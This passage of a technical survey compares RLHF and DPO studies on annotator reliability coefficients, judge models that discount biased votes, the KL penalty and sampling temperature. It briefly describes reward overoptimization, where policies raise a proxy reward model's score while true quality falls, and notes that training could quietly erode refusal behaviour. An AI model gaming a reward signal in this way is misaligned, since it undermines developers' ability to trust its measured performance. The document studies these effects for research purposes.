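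Chan and colleagues' comparison may overstate the harm of assuming random errors, because it used b̂ = 10, the kind of high value that Ghosal and colleagues found risky. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who both neglected the future and focused on the best moment, regret was 0.37 with b̂ = 1 and 0.11 with the fitted b̂, not far from the 0.05 they achieved with the correct model of the bias. But fitting b̂ didn't help with over-optimistic people. At some strengths of this bias, every candidate goal explained the behaviour about equally well, so no value of b̂ could identify the right one.

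### A separate coefficient for each person

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let the rationality coefficient b vary with both the teacher and the question. They created four simulated teachers, each reliable in one area and increasingly erratic outside it, and used the teachers' comparisons to train a simulated robot on two tasks. On a walking task, the robot earned an average of 259 points when a random teacher answered each question and 890 when the most expert one did. On a pole-balancing task, the averages were 396 and 756, but the results varied so much across five runs that this difference is less certain. The algorithm knew each teacher's expertise in advance, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be possible with real people.

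*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated 21 teachers, with known values of b from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. An algorithm that picked the teacher whose answer was expected to be most informative learned the teachers' tastes faster than one that always asked the most reliable teacher. It began with reliable teachers, who showed which restaurant was better, and moved on to more erratic ones, whose occasional mistakes showed how close the two restaurants were in value. Shirali and colleagues' example, in which noisier votes gave a better ranking, depends on the same effect. A follow-up, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), also accounts for what each teacher charges.

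In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, all the teachers wanted the same thing. Yamagata and colleagues (2024) show in *Relatively Rational* that when people share the same values, an algorithm can infer the ratio of one person's b to another's from their choices alone, without calibration questions. But if their values differ, the algorithm will attribute the difference to reliability.

Suppose an algorithm assumes that Ana and Ben, who wanted opposite answers, share Ana's values. If it allows only positive coefficients, the best it can do is treat Ben's choices as random. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative coefficients, so the algorithm can reverse the votes of someone who is consistently wrong. Reversing the sign of every coefficient and every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method needs most judges to be reliable.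 In simulations that met this condition, it identified the right direction about 99% of the time. It also improved robot training when some judges were deliberately misleading. But if most judges agreed with Ana across many questions and Ben sincerely disagreed, the method would count Ben's votes for B as votes for A.

### Annotator reliability in language model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The method assumes that each comparison has a hidden "true preference". It alternates between inferring that preference from the votes and estimating how often each annotator reports it correctly, until both estimates stop changing. Comparisons on which reliable annotators agree then count for more in DPO training. An evenly split comparison gets half weight, and a unanimous one can get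 almost full weight. The method also discards comparisons it infers to be ties.

Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training. They say the true preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But an annotator with a stable but unusual taste will often contradict the summary and get a low reliability score.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes a score that avoids this problem by measuring whether an annotator gives the same answer at different times, under different wordings and with the options in a different order. Ben's unpopular taste wouldn't lower his score as long as he expressed it consistently.

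When annotators label only a few items each, the designer's starting assumption also affects the estimates. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional judgments, starts from a prior distribution that puts the average annotator's reliability at 0.83. Its documentation describes the results as model estimates, not independent measures of accuracy. The coefficient's name can also hide an assumption. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats it as a measure of commitment, from 0 for someone who labels at random to 1 for someone fully committed. A low score then suggests that the annotator isn't trying, even if they have different preferences.

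### A language model that looks for bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own rationality coefficient, b̂, so that reward models learn less from choices that reflect cognitive biases. Its main example is the famous Linda problem, which describes a philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

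A second language model, which serves as a judge, reads the prompt, the two answers and the person's choice. It produces a number D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice. The coefficient is then

b̂ = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the value of D at which b̂ falls to one half and k controls how abruptly it falls. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the settings for the larger of two datasets, the formula gives these values:

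| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b̂ | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In the reward model's training loss, b̂ multiplies the gap between the two scores, so a comparison with a b̂ close to zero barely affects training. At k = 30, the formula works much like a switch.

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, one correct and one typical of the bias. They simulated annotators who voted for the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these votes, used it to train a language model with seven billion parameters, and tested the result on new questions.

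| Biased votes per correct vote | Correct answers with b̂ = 1 | Correct answers with variable b̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These results are for 2,900 CogBias questions, each answered ten times. The model got 42.4% right before this training. Setting b̂ to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every comparison worked no better than setting it to 1, since a uniform b̂ only rescales the scores. Choosing b̂ at random for each comparison didn't help either. The drop to 1.8% is also an example of majority amplification. A quarter of the votes favoured the correct answer, but it almost disappeared after training with a KL coefficient of only 0.04.

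With variable coefficients, the model answered 49% of BRU questions correctly, compared with 9% to 10% with the alternatives. It did about eight points better than before training, but this gain was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. The first model's performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed after the CogBias training.

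The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases in CogBias where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, variable coefficients raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with b̂ = 1. For the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores and found that the coefficients still favoured correct votes on balance when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%. They recalculated the coefficients but didn't retrain a model with them.

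### How the researchers chose k and θ

According to the main text, Horter and colleagues tried combinations of k and θ on a validation set and kept the one that best separated correct choices from biased ones, which requires knowing which choices are correct. The appendix describes a different method for BRU, which set k to 100 and θ to the median of the judge's scores on the training answers, without using labels for which answers were correct. For CogBias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge tended to favor the wrong choice, and reversed its scores there. They write that the system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias", but on CogBias it relied partly on known answers.

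A median cut-off puts about half of the answers above θ whether or not people were biased. With k = 100, a score only 0.05 above θ reduces b̂ to less than 0.01. The rule would still discount some answers on questions of taste, where nobody has a list of correct answers.

### Whose choices count as mistakes

The judge's score depends on which answer the person chose. Horter and colleagues also tried a score that depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. Accuracy on BRU then fell to 9.4%, about the same as with b̂ = 1. They explain that such a score also discounts the choices of people who resist the bias, which are especially informative.

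A coefficient that depends on the choice doesn't measure how reliably someone chooses. In the Bradley-Terry model, b̂ is the same whichever answer the person picks, so the probabilities of the two choices add up to 1. With Horter and colleagues' formula they generally don't, and the coefficient acts instead as a weight on votes for one side. Suppose 75 people choose a biased answer, for which D is 0.6, and 25 choose the correct one, for which D is 0.3. With b̂ = 1, the biased answer scores 1.1 points higher. With the variable coefficients from the table, the correct answer scores about 5.8 points higher, because the coefficient on each of its votes is nearly 400 times as large.

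This is a good result for the Linda problem, where the majority made a logical error. The same arithmetic would apply to the 73 judges who preferred a warm answer for the panicking speaker. If the judge model classified their preference for comfort as a bias and gave it a D of 0.6, the 27 votes for the blunt answer would win. Whose votes are discounted would then depend on the judge model and on the people who chose it and wrote its instructions.

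Horter and colleagues recognize "the risk of paternalism" in letting a language model overrule what people say they want. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is strong for errors of logic or probability but weaker for some of the other tendencies they discuss. A person could fully understand that they care more about losses than equal gains, or that they strongly prefer immediate rewards, and still endorse that tendency.

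*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts using annotators as an extension of the designers' own judgment with using them as independent evidence. It cites Anthropic's 2022 work, in which crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, as an example of the second approach. Using a judge model that discounts some of their interpretations moves back towards the first.

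Explaining the suspected error to the annotators and asking them to choose again would test for mistakes more directly. People who see why Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller would probably change their answer. People who want comfort before a presentation might not, which would be a reason to keep their votes. Horter and colleagues describe the correct answer as the one a person might reach by careful reasoning, but they could not run this test because their annotators were simulated.

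## Experiments that vary the KL coefficient

To study the KL coefficient, β, researchers train the same model several times and change only the weight of the penalty. Choosing how to compare the results is harder, because the reward model's own score is a poor measure of quality. A lower β lets the policy reach a higher score whether or not its answers are better. Each experiment therefore needs another measure, and that measure largely determines which β looks best.

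### Protection against a faulty reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, so that every answer had a known true score. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on the gold model's labels, and then trained language models to get high scores from these proxies.

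As a policy moved away from the reference policy, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

gold score = d · (a − c · log d),

where a reflects the early gains and c reflects how quickly the imitation's errors take over. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/c − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks.

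An invented example shows how much can depend on β. Suppose a = 0.6, c = 0.2, and the imitation's score keeps growing as 0.6 · d. Training maximizes 0.6 · d − β · d², so it ends at d = 0.3/β.

| β | KL divergence | Imitation's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.14 |
| 0.04 | 56 | 4.5 | 1.48 |
| 0.02 | 225 | 9.0 | 0.88 |
| 0.015 | 400 | 12.0 | 0.02 |

At β = 0.04, training ends almost exactly at the peak. Halving β to 0.02 loses 41% of the gain, and lowering it to 0.015 loses nearly all of it, even though the imitation's score improves each time.

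Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at a given distance from the reference policy did not measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle closer to that policy, much as stopping early would have. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their other settings.

Such an experiment can find the best β by the gold model's standard, but the gold model also gives each answer a single score. If it scored the warm answer higher, the 27 judges who preferred bluntness would not affect the choice of β.

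### Score against distance

Real training has no gold model, so researchers often plot the reward model's score against the KL divergence and look for the method that scores highest at a given divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison over a range of β values between proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and the paper's own method, KLQ.

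Both algorithms apply the penalty token by token, which is valid because the expected divergences at each token add up to the divergence for the whole answer. In KLQ, β also affects how the algorithm converts scores into probabilities, because KLQ trains the model so that β · log(π/π_ref) for a token, plus an estimate of the value of the text so far, predicts the finished answer's penalized score.

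Brown and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues from an Anthropic dataset. The two algorithms reached very similar combinations of score and distance, and the researchers attribute most of the differences to noise. Some policies that moved further scored lower, so the results didn't form a smooth curve. The researchers lacked the computing power for many repeat runs, so their sweep can't distinguish between neighbouring values of β.

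When GPT-4o mini compared the two algorithms' answers, it chose KLQ's more often at every β on both datasets, especially at high β on the summaries. The test used only 32 prompts per dataset, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. A 60% win rate over 64 independent verdicts has an 80% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 68%, and two verdicts on the same pair are not fully independent. Still, the result fits a limitation of the KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved but not whether it moved in a good direction. Two policies with the same score and the same KL divergence can write quite different answers.

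### A separate coefficient for each comparison

Standard DPO uses one β for every comparison. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may be suboptimal, because the penalty stands in for a limit on how far the policy can move, and the right limit may differ between comparisons. The paper introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts the coefficient for each comparison, whereas an earlier method, β-DPO, adjusted it for each batch.

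DPO treats the policy as a predictor of the judges' choices. The predicted chance that a judge picks the chosen answer is

σ(β · (z − γ)),

where z is the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one under the current policy, and γ is the same quantity under the reference policy. For each comparison, ε-DPO estimates whether training with a slightly different β would have produced a larger z. Training extra models to find out would cost too much, so Lee and colleagues approximate them from logits that DPO has already computed. If f is a logit from the current policy and f_ref the matching logit from the reference policy, the estimates are

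A lower β corresponds to (1 + ε) · f − ε · f_ref, and a higher β to (1 − ε) · f + ε · f_ref.

If z grows steadily as β falls, the comparison's coefficient becomes β/(1 + ε). If z grows steadily as β rises, the coefficient becomes β/(1 − ε). Otherwise it stays at β. The average coefficient over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

Suppose each answer is a single token, the reference policy favours the chosen answer by a logit gap of 1, and training has widened the gap to 2. With ε = 0.01, the estimated gap is 2.01 for a lower β and 1.99 for a higher one, so the method lowers β from 0.1 to 0.099. If training had instead narrowed the gap to 0.5, the estimates would be 0.495 and 0.505, and β would rise to 0.101. The method therefore weakens the penalty on comparisons where the policy has moved towards the label and strengthens it where the policy has moved away. β would fall from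 0.1 to 0.037 if every comparison lowered it for 100 steps in a row.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from four language models. The method outperformed most rival variants of DPO on three chatbot benchmarks. They also trained a model with two billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues, and the method balanced win rate and KL divergence better than TR-DPO, which periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one.

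Varying the coefficient this way doesn't separate factual errors from minority tastes, because ε-DPO responds only to whether the policy agrees with a label.

### Mathematics with checkable answers

Developers now train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. The program typically gives a solution 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if not. Such a checker has fewer errors for a policy to exploit than a reward model does, which weakens the original case for the KL penalty.

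The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes solutions with positive results more likely and the rest less likely. A KL penalty is optional.

In theory, the penalty should hardly affect accuracy here. The best policy multiplies the odds of a right solution against a wrong one by e^(1/β), which at β = 0.001 is e^1000. A policy trained all the way to that optimum would almost never be wrong on any problem that the reference policy could realistically solve. The penalty would still matter for the mix of correct solutions, which would keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference policy. Any effect on accuracy must therefore arise on the way to the optimum. (GRPO also rescales the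 scores, so its values of β aren't comparable with those for ordinary RLHF.)

*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved on the first attempt on five benchmarks. The last column gives the average percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| β | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GaoKao 2024 | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
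|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 11.2 | 61.5 | 43.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 10.3 | 60.8 | 43.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 10.0 | 60.1 | 42.5 | 77.0 |

Removing the KL penalty (β = 0) gave the best first-attempt scores on all five benchmarks, 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than with β = 0.001. Xu and colleagues don't report margins of error for these results. They also noticed that performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when they continued training for hundreds of steps.

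They attribute the good results at β = 0 partly to their algorithm, AGPO, which relies mainly on making wrong solutions less likely. When six of eight solutions are right, GRPO gives each right solution a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, while AGPO gives them 0.23 and −1.69. If training strongly reinforces solutions that the model already finds, the model often becomes less likely to try others. Suppressing a wrong solution spreads its probability over all other outputs.

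Two other algorithms in the same study support this explanation. Neither used a KL penalty, but only one clearly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Before training, the model solved 96.7% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. After training, it solved 92.3% with the algorithm that gave right and wrong solutions equal weight, and 96.6% with the one that gave right solutions a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

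Xu and colleagues' main comparison is less clear, because they ran GRPO with β = 0.005 and AGPO with β = 0. When AGPO used β = 0.001, its first-attempt accuracy on MATH, Olympiad and AIME 2024 was within 0.1 points of GRPO's. Dropping the KL penalty may therefore account for most of AGPO's lead on first attempts, and running GRPO at β = 0 would test this directly. With 256 attempts, AGPO still led by 1.6 to 3.3 points when it used the penalty, so this lead probably comes from its weights.

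*GPG* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends training without a KL penalty. It says that adding a constraint hurt performance, but the table it cites compares ways of normalizing the reward and contains no result for a KL penalty. The closest evidence in the paper is a comparison on the same mathematics model, where a simpler algorithm averaged 45.3% on five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 43.7%. The simpler algorithm lacked both the KL penalty and GRPO's other safeguard, clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability.

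This gain also depends heavily on two problems from AIME 2024, the benchmark with the largest difference. The score on its 30 problems rose from five correct (16.7%) to seven (23.3%). Without those two problems, the average gain would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.3. Chu and colleagues later raised the average to 48.3%, but mostly by correcting how the algorithm averages over problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong.

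### What the model forgets

A mathematics benchmark can't show whether a model has become worse at other tasks. To check for this, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, using GRPO with and without the KL penalty. They tracked its performance on general benchmarks as well as on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures.

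Without the penalty, the model improved faster at first and scored higher on MathVista at most points in training. Later its score began to fall, while the penalized model's score kept rising. The penalized model also did consistently better on the general benchmarks, and its results fluctuated less during training. Hong and colleagues attribute the late decline to forgetting, because the unpenalized model drifts steadily further from the knowledge in the reference policy.

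They responded by varying β between solutions. If a fraction d of the attempts at a problem are wrong, each correct solution to it gets the coefficient

β · (1 − e^(e(d − 1))),

and wrong solutions keep the full β. When half the attempts fail, a correct solution gets 74% of the usual penalty. When seven out of eight fail, it gets 29%. The model can then move furthest on problems that the reference policy rarely solves, where staying close to it has the least to offer.

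Together with an extra penalty on long wrong answers, this raised the MathVista score from the original model's 57.8% to 66.2%. Scores on two general benchmarks also rose, from 54.1% to 61.3% on MMStar and from 47.6% to 48.9% on MMMU. Hong and colleagues also describe two projects that vary β over time. One adds the KL penalty only in the second stage of training, and the other raises β gradually.

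Chu and colleagues also looked for forgetting and found none. After training without a penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.22 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and 0.38 points higher on a Chinese equivalent. They conclude that their method is safe for general abilities. But their training runs for this model lasted only 50 or 100 steps, and its MMLU score didn't change in 25 of the 57 subjects. This suggests that training had barely changed the model, whereas the decline that Hong and colleagues saw came later in training.

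The penalty also protects against forgetting, but only indirectly, because training computes the KL divergence only on the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty measures how far the model's mathematical writing has changed but not how far its answers to medical questions have. It protects other abilities only because they depend on the same parameters. A developer who wants to preserve a specific behaviour could include prompts that test it, so the effect of a given β also depends on the choice of prompts.

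### When success is rare

The largest effect of removing a penalty comes from a much smaller experiment. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer, a tiny version of the network used in language models, to reverse a string made up of two symbols. The model started with random parameters and earned a reward only if the entire string was right. The table shows the percentage of strings containing any mistake after training with GRPO, averaged over 20 runs.

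| Length of string | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

At the start of training, a random string of length 7 is right one time in 128. About 94% of groups of eight attempts therefore contain no success, and a group whose scores are all equal gives GRPO no information about the task. The algorithm also used each batch for four rounds of updates. Kaddour argues that without a KL penalty, the updates from the few informative groups push the policy too far from the one that produced the data.

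Another test supports this. When Kaddour removed groups whose attempts all scored the same from a similar run, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Those groups carried no information about which attempts were better, but their KL terms still pulled the policy back.

Kaddour had no trained starting model to preserve, and so penalized departure from the policy's most recent snapshot, with a coefficient of 0.04. This differs from the penalty that β has stood for so far. The snapshot is updated with every batch, so the policy can end up anywhere if it gets there gradually.

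The coefficient mainly controls the pace of training when the snapshot moves, but it also determines where training ends when the reference policy is frozen. Kaddour's own algorithm, TPO, illustrates the first case. It trains towards a target proportional to p · e^(u/η), where p is an attempt's probability under the snapshot, u is its standardized score and η plays the role of β. In a version of the task with ten symbols, Kaddour varied η from 0.25 to 4. The number of steps needed to bring the error down to 1% ranged from 67 to 260, but the final error never exceeded 1%.

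### Why the results conflict

| Study | Starting model | Penalty removed | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trained for mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Departure from a frozen model | First attempts 1.3 points better on average, but very long runs decline |
| Chu and colleagues | Trained for mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Departure from a frozen model, together with clipping | 1.6 points better on average |
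| Hong and colleagues | Trained on images and text, 3 billion parameters | Departure from a frozen model | Faster early gains, later decline, weaker general ability |
| Kaddour | Random parameters, two layers | Departure from the latest snapshot | Error rises from 14.5% to 66.6% or more |

The starting model probably explains much of the disagreement. Before Xu and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63.1% of the MATH problems on the first attempt, so most groups would have contained both right and wrong solutions. Kaddour's model had to find its first successes by luck, and a few bad updates could ruin the search. Even for large models, these results don't show what would happen on problems the model almost never solves.

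How useful the penalty appears also depends on training time. Both Xu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues saw models trained without a penalty do well and then decline, so a team that stops early could reasonably conclude that the penalty only hinders training. Gao and colleagues found something similar with reward models, where a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The causes may differ, because a reward model's errors can make its score misleading, whereas a mathematics checker can stay accurate while the model being trained loses other knowledge.

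The remaining disagreement comes from which abilities each team counted. β = 0 looks slightly better on mathematics alone, but Hong and colleagues' results favour the penalty when general ability counts too. More data could clarify the size of each effect, but a developer would still have to decide how many points on a general benchmark a point in mathematics is worth.

### What developers measure

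Teams that vary β in RLHF and DPO usually report the reward model's score, the KL divergence and how often a judge prefers the answers. Teams that train reasoning models report accuracy, sometimes with the success rate over many attempts or scores on a few general benchmarks. These measures cover the goals of the training and some of its side effects on knowledge.

The scores in the tables above would largely miss a loss of safety behaviour. Earlier training may have taught a model to refuse requests for help with a crime, and a mathematics run at β = 0 could weaken that habit without changing any of those scores. Lee and colleagues did use harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, but a win rate on those comparisons measures how well the new training worked, not which refusals the model has lost since the reference policy. To measure that loss, a team would give the reference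 policy and each trained model the same dangerous requests and count the refusals at each β.

The usual measures are no better at detecting a loss of opinions. The success rate over 256 attempts comes closest, because it reflects how many approaches a model can still find, but it counts only approaches that lead to the one correct answer. A question about how to comfort a nervous speaker has no single correct answer, and a higher average score on such a prompt can be a sign of the loss. In the running example, a developer who chose β by average score would record an increase from 80% to 100% warm answers as an improvement of 0.2 points.

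A direct test would take little compute. A team could ask each trained model the same question 100 times and compare the mix of answers with the judges' votes. If the true share of blunt answers were 27%, the measured share would usually fall within nine percentage points of that, which is precise enough to distinguish a model that reflects the judges' split from one that almost never gives the blunt answer.

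## Experiments that vary the sampling temperature

In theory, a high enough sampling temperature, T, cancels majority amplification when each answer is a single token, but it makes longer text incoherent. Slocum and colleagues tested this on real models by comparing a DPO model sampled at higher T with a model trained using Soft Preference Learning, their method that gives variety its own weight, α, during training.

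### Two ways to restore variety

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, with β = 0.1 throughout. They sampled from the DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5. For Soft Preference Learning, they trained separate models with α/β between 1 and 11, a ratio that acts as a temperature on whole answers.

Each model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. The researchers measured variety by comparing the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and by asking GPT-4o mini to rate how much the answers differed in logic and in content. They measured quality by a separate reward model's score, the win rate on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, and closeness to the reference policy.

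The three measures of variety and three of quality give nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than raising T alone in all nine. When the researchers combined high temperatures with cutoffs that remove unlikely tokens, Soft Preference Learning beat every alternative in six. Three of the nine use closeness to the reference policy as the measure of quality, and a user might not consider that quality.

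In two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same doctor's name at T = 1. At T = 1.4 the names varied more, but one story turned into misspelled words and fragments of computer code halfway through. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 produced a similar increase in variety with much less damage to the text.

Slocum and colleagues also collected 32 answers to each of 60 political statements, and GPT-4o mini rated each answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For the median statement, DPO's ratings were more spread out at T = 1.4 than at T = 1, and about as spread out as those for Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2. But one answer at T = 1.4 broke down into fragments of several languages, and GPT-4o mini still rated it as strong agreement, so some of the apparent range of opinion may be noise. The test also included no human answers to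 compare against, so it can't show whether either method reproduces a real population's views.

### Many attempts at one problem

Variety can also help a model solve math problems if it can try many times. Slocum and colleagues trained another seven-billion-parameter model and sampled 128 solutions from it for each of 200 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They called a problem hard if Mistral-7B-Instruct needed more than 64 attempts to solve it, and medium if it needed 5 to 64.

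| Setting | Medium, first attempt | Medium, 128 attempts | Hard, first attempt | Hard, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, T = 1 | 9.0% | 85.3% | 1.4% | 48.8% |
| DPO, T = 1.1 | 6.1% | 80.2% | 1.2% | 54.1% |
| DPO, T = 1.2 | 3.6% | 63.9% | 0.6% | 21.7% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | 5.8% | 81.1% | 1.2% | 58.3% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 | 5.2% | 74.4% | 0.9% | 43.1% |

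A little extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 12% to 23%, while lowering p from 50% to 40% leaves that chance at almost 100%. The average chance over many problems can therefore rise even when most individual attempts become less likely to succeed. But someone has to recognize the correct solution among the 128. A user who asks a problem of medium difficulty once is less likely to get the right answer at T = 1.1 than at T = 1.

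The advantage of Soft Preference Learning over temperature was less consistent on MATH, a harder set of problems. On the hardest MATH problems, DPO solved 28.0% within 128 attempts at T = 1 and 30.6% at T = 1.1. Soft Preference Learning solved 29.2% at α/β = 1.1 and 31.9% at α/β = 1.2. When the researchers added a cutoff for unlikely tokens to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems. Each hard set was part of a 200-problem sample, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

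Slocum and colleagues also tested calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been before preference training. Models trained with a higher α/β were about as accurate as the DPO model but better calibrated, and as α/β rose, their calibration eventually surpassed that of the starting model. Each answer was a single letter, so raising T on the DPO model should also have reduced its overconfidence. Slocum and colleagues accept that temperature works well in such cases.

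### The spread of human opinion

Survey questions should also suit experiments that vary the temperature, because the answer is often a single number or letter. Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, which is called silicon sampling. They need the simulated answers to vary as much as real ones, but the simulated answers usually vary far less. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the standard deviation of simulated answers averaged about 24% of that in the World Values Survey.

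Several studies found that changing the sampling temperature (T) has little effect on model outputs. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) generated complete samples from GPT, Gemini and Grok models at T = 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the averages and spreads hardly changed. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that a model's ratings remained highly stable even between T = 0 and T = 2. It explains that temperature can only reshape the probabilities a model already has. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, repeated sampling will keep returning it.

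In the running example, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the warm answer 99.995% of the time. If each answer were a single token, sampling at T = 2 would lower this only to 99.3%, still far above the judges' 73%.

Temperatures that high are rarely usable. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models gave incoherent responses at T = 2. At T = 1.5, open-source models broke the required answer format so often that the researchers had to skip more than 70% of responses.

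A higher temperature can widen the spread of a model's answers without making them resemble those of a human population. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested two models whose answers became more varied as the temperature rose, but invalid answers also became much more common. One of them, Phi-3 prompted to play different people, still varied too little at high temperatures.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated respondents' complete sets of answers to 100 questions from two US surveys. They measured how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated one, concentrating on the worst-matched people, and divided this by the equivalent distance between real respondents. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. Six models scored between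 1.20 and 1.37. In a smaller test, varying T from 0.1 to 1.5 changed each model's score by at most 0.033, but higher temperatures produced more simulated people whose combinations of answers were unlike those of any real respondent. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found that correlations between different questionnaires moved further from the human ones as T rose above each model's default.

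*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that a higher temperature also tends to pull the average answer on an ordered scale towards the middle. Suppose a model rates its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5 and gives these ratings probabilities of 1%, 1%, 3%, 15% and 80%. Its average rating is 4.7 at T = 1 and 4.1 at T = 2. If people really average 4.7 but vary more than the model does, raising T brings the model's spread closer to theirs but makes its average too low.

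Temperature works better when researchers can fit it to real data. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) measured the average distance between a Llama model's answers and people's answers. A single fitted temperature reduced this distance from 0.22 to 0.17, and a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. But fitting a temperature to a question requires the human answers that the model is supposed to predict. Fine-tuning the model on other questions gave an average distance of 0.13 on unseen ones.

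Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, also trained their models. They trained small additions to two models on personality questionnaires from 15,775 people, so that each simulated person had a particular mix of traits. They then drew answers at random from the models' probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, because the structure of real questionnaire data depends partly on such variation. On questions left out of training, the simulated answers grouped into five personality traits much as people's do, with an average similarity of about 0.85 out of 1. When the personality was described in the prompt instead, the similarity was about half as high.

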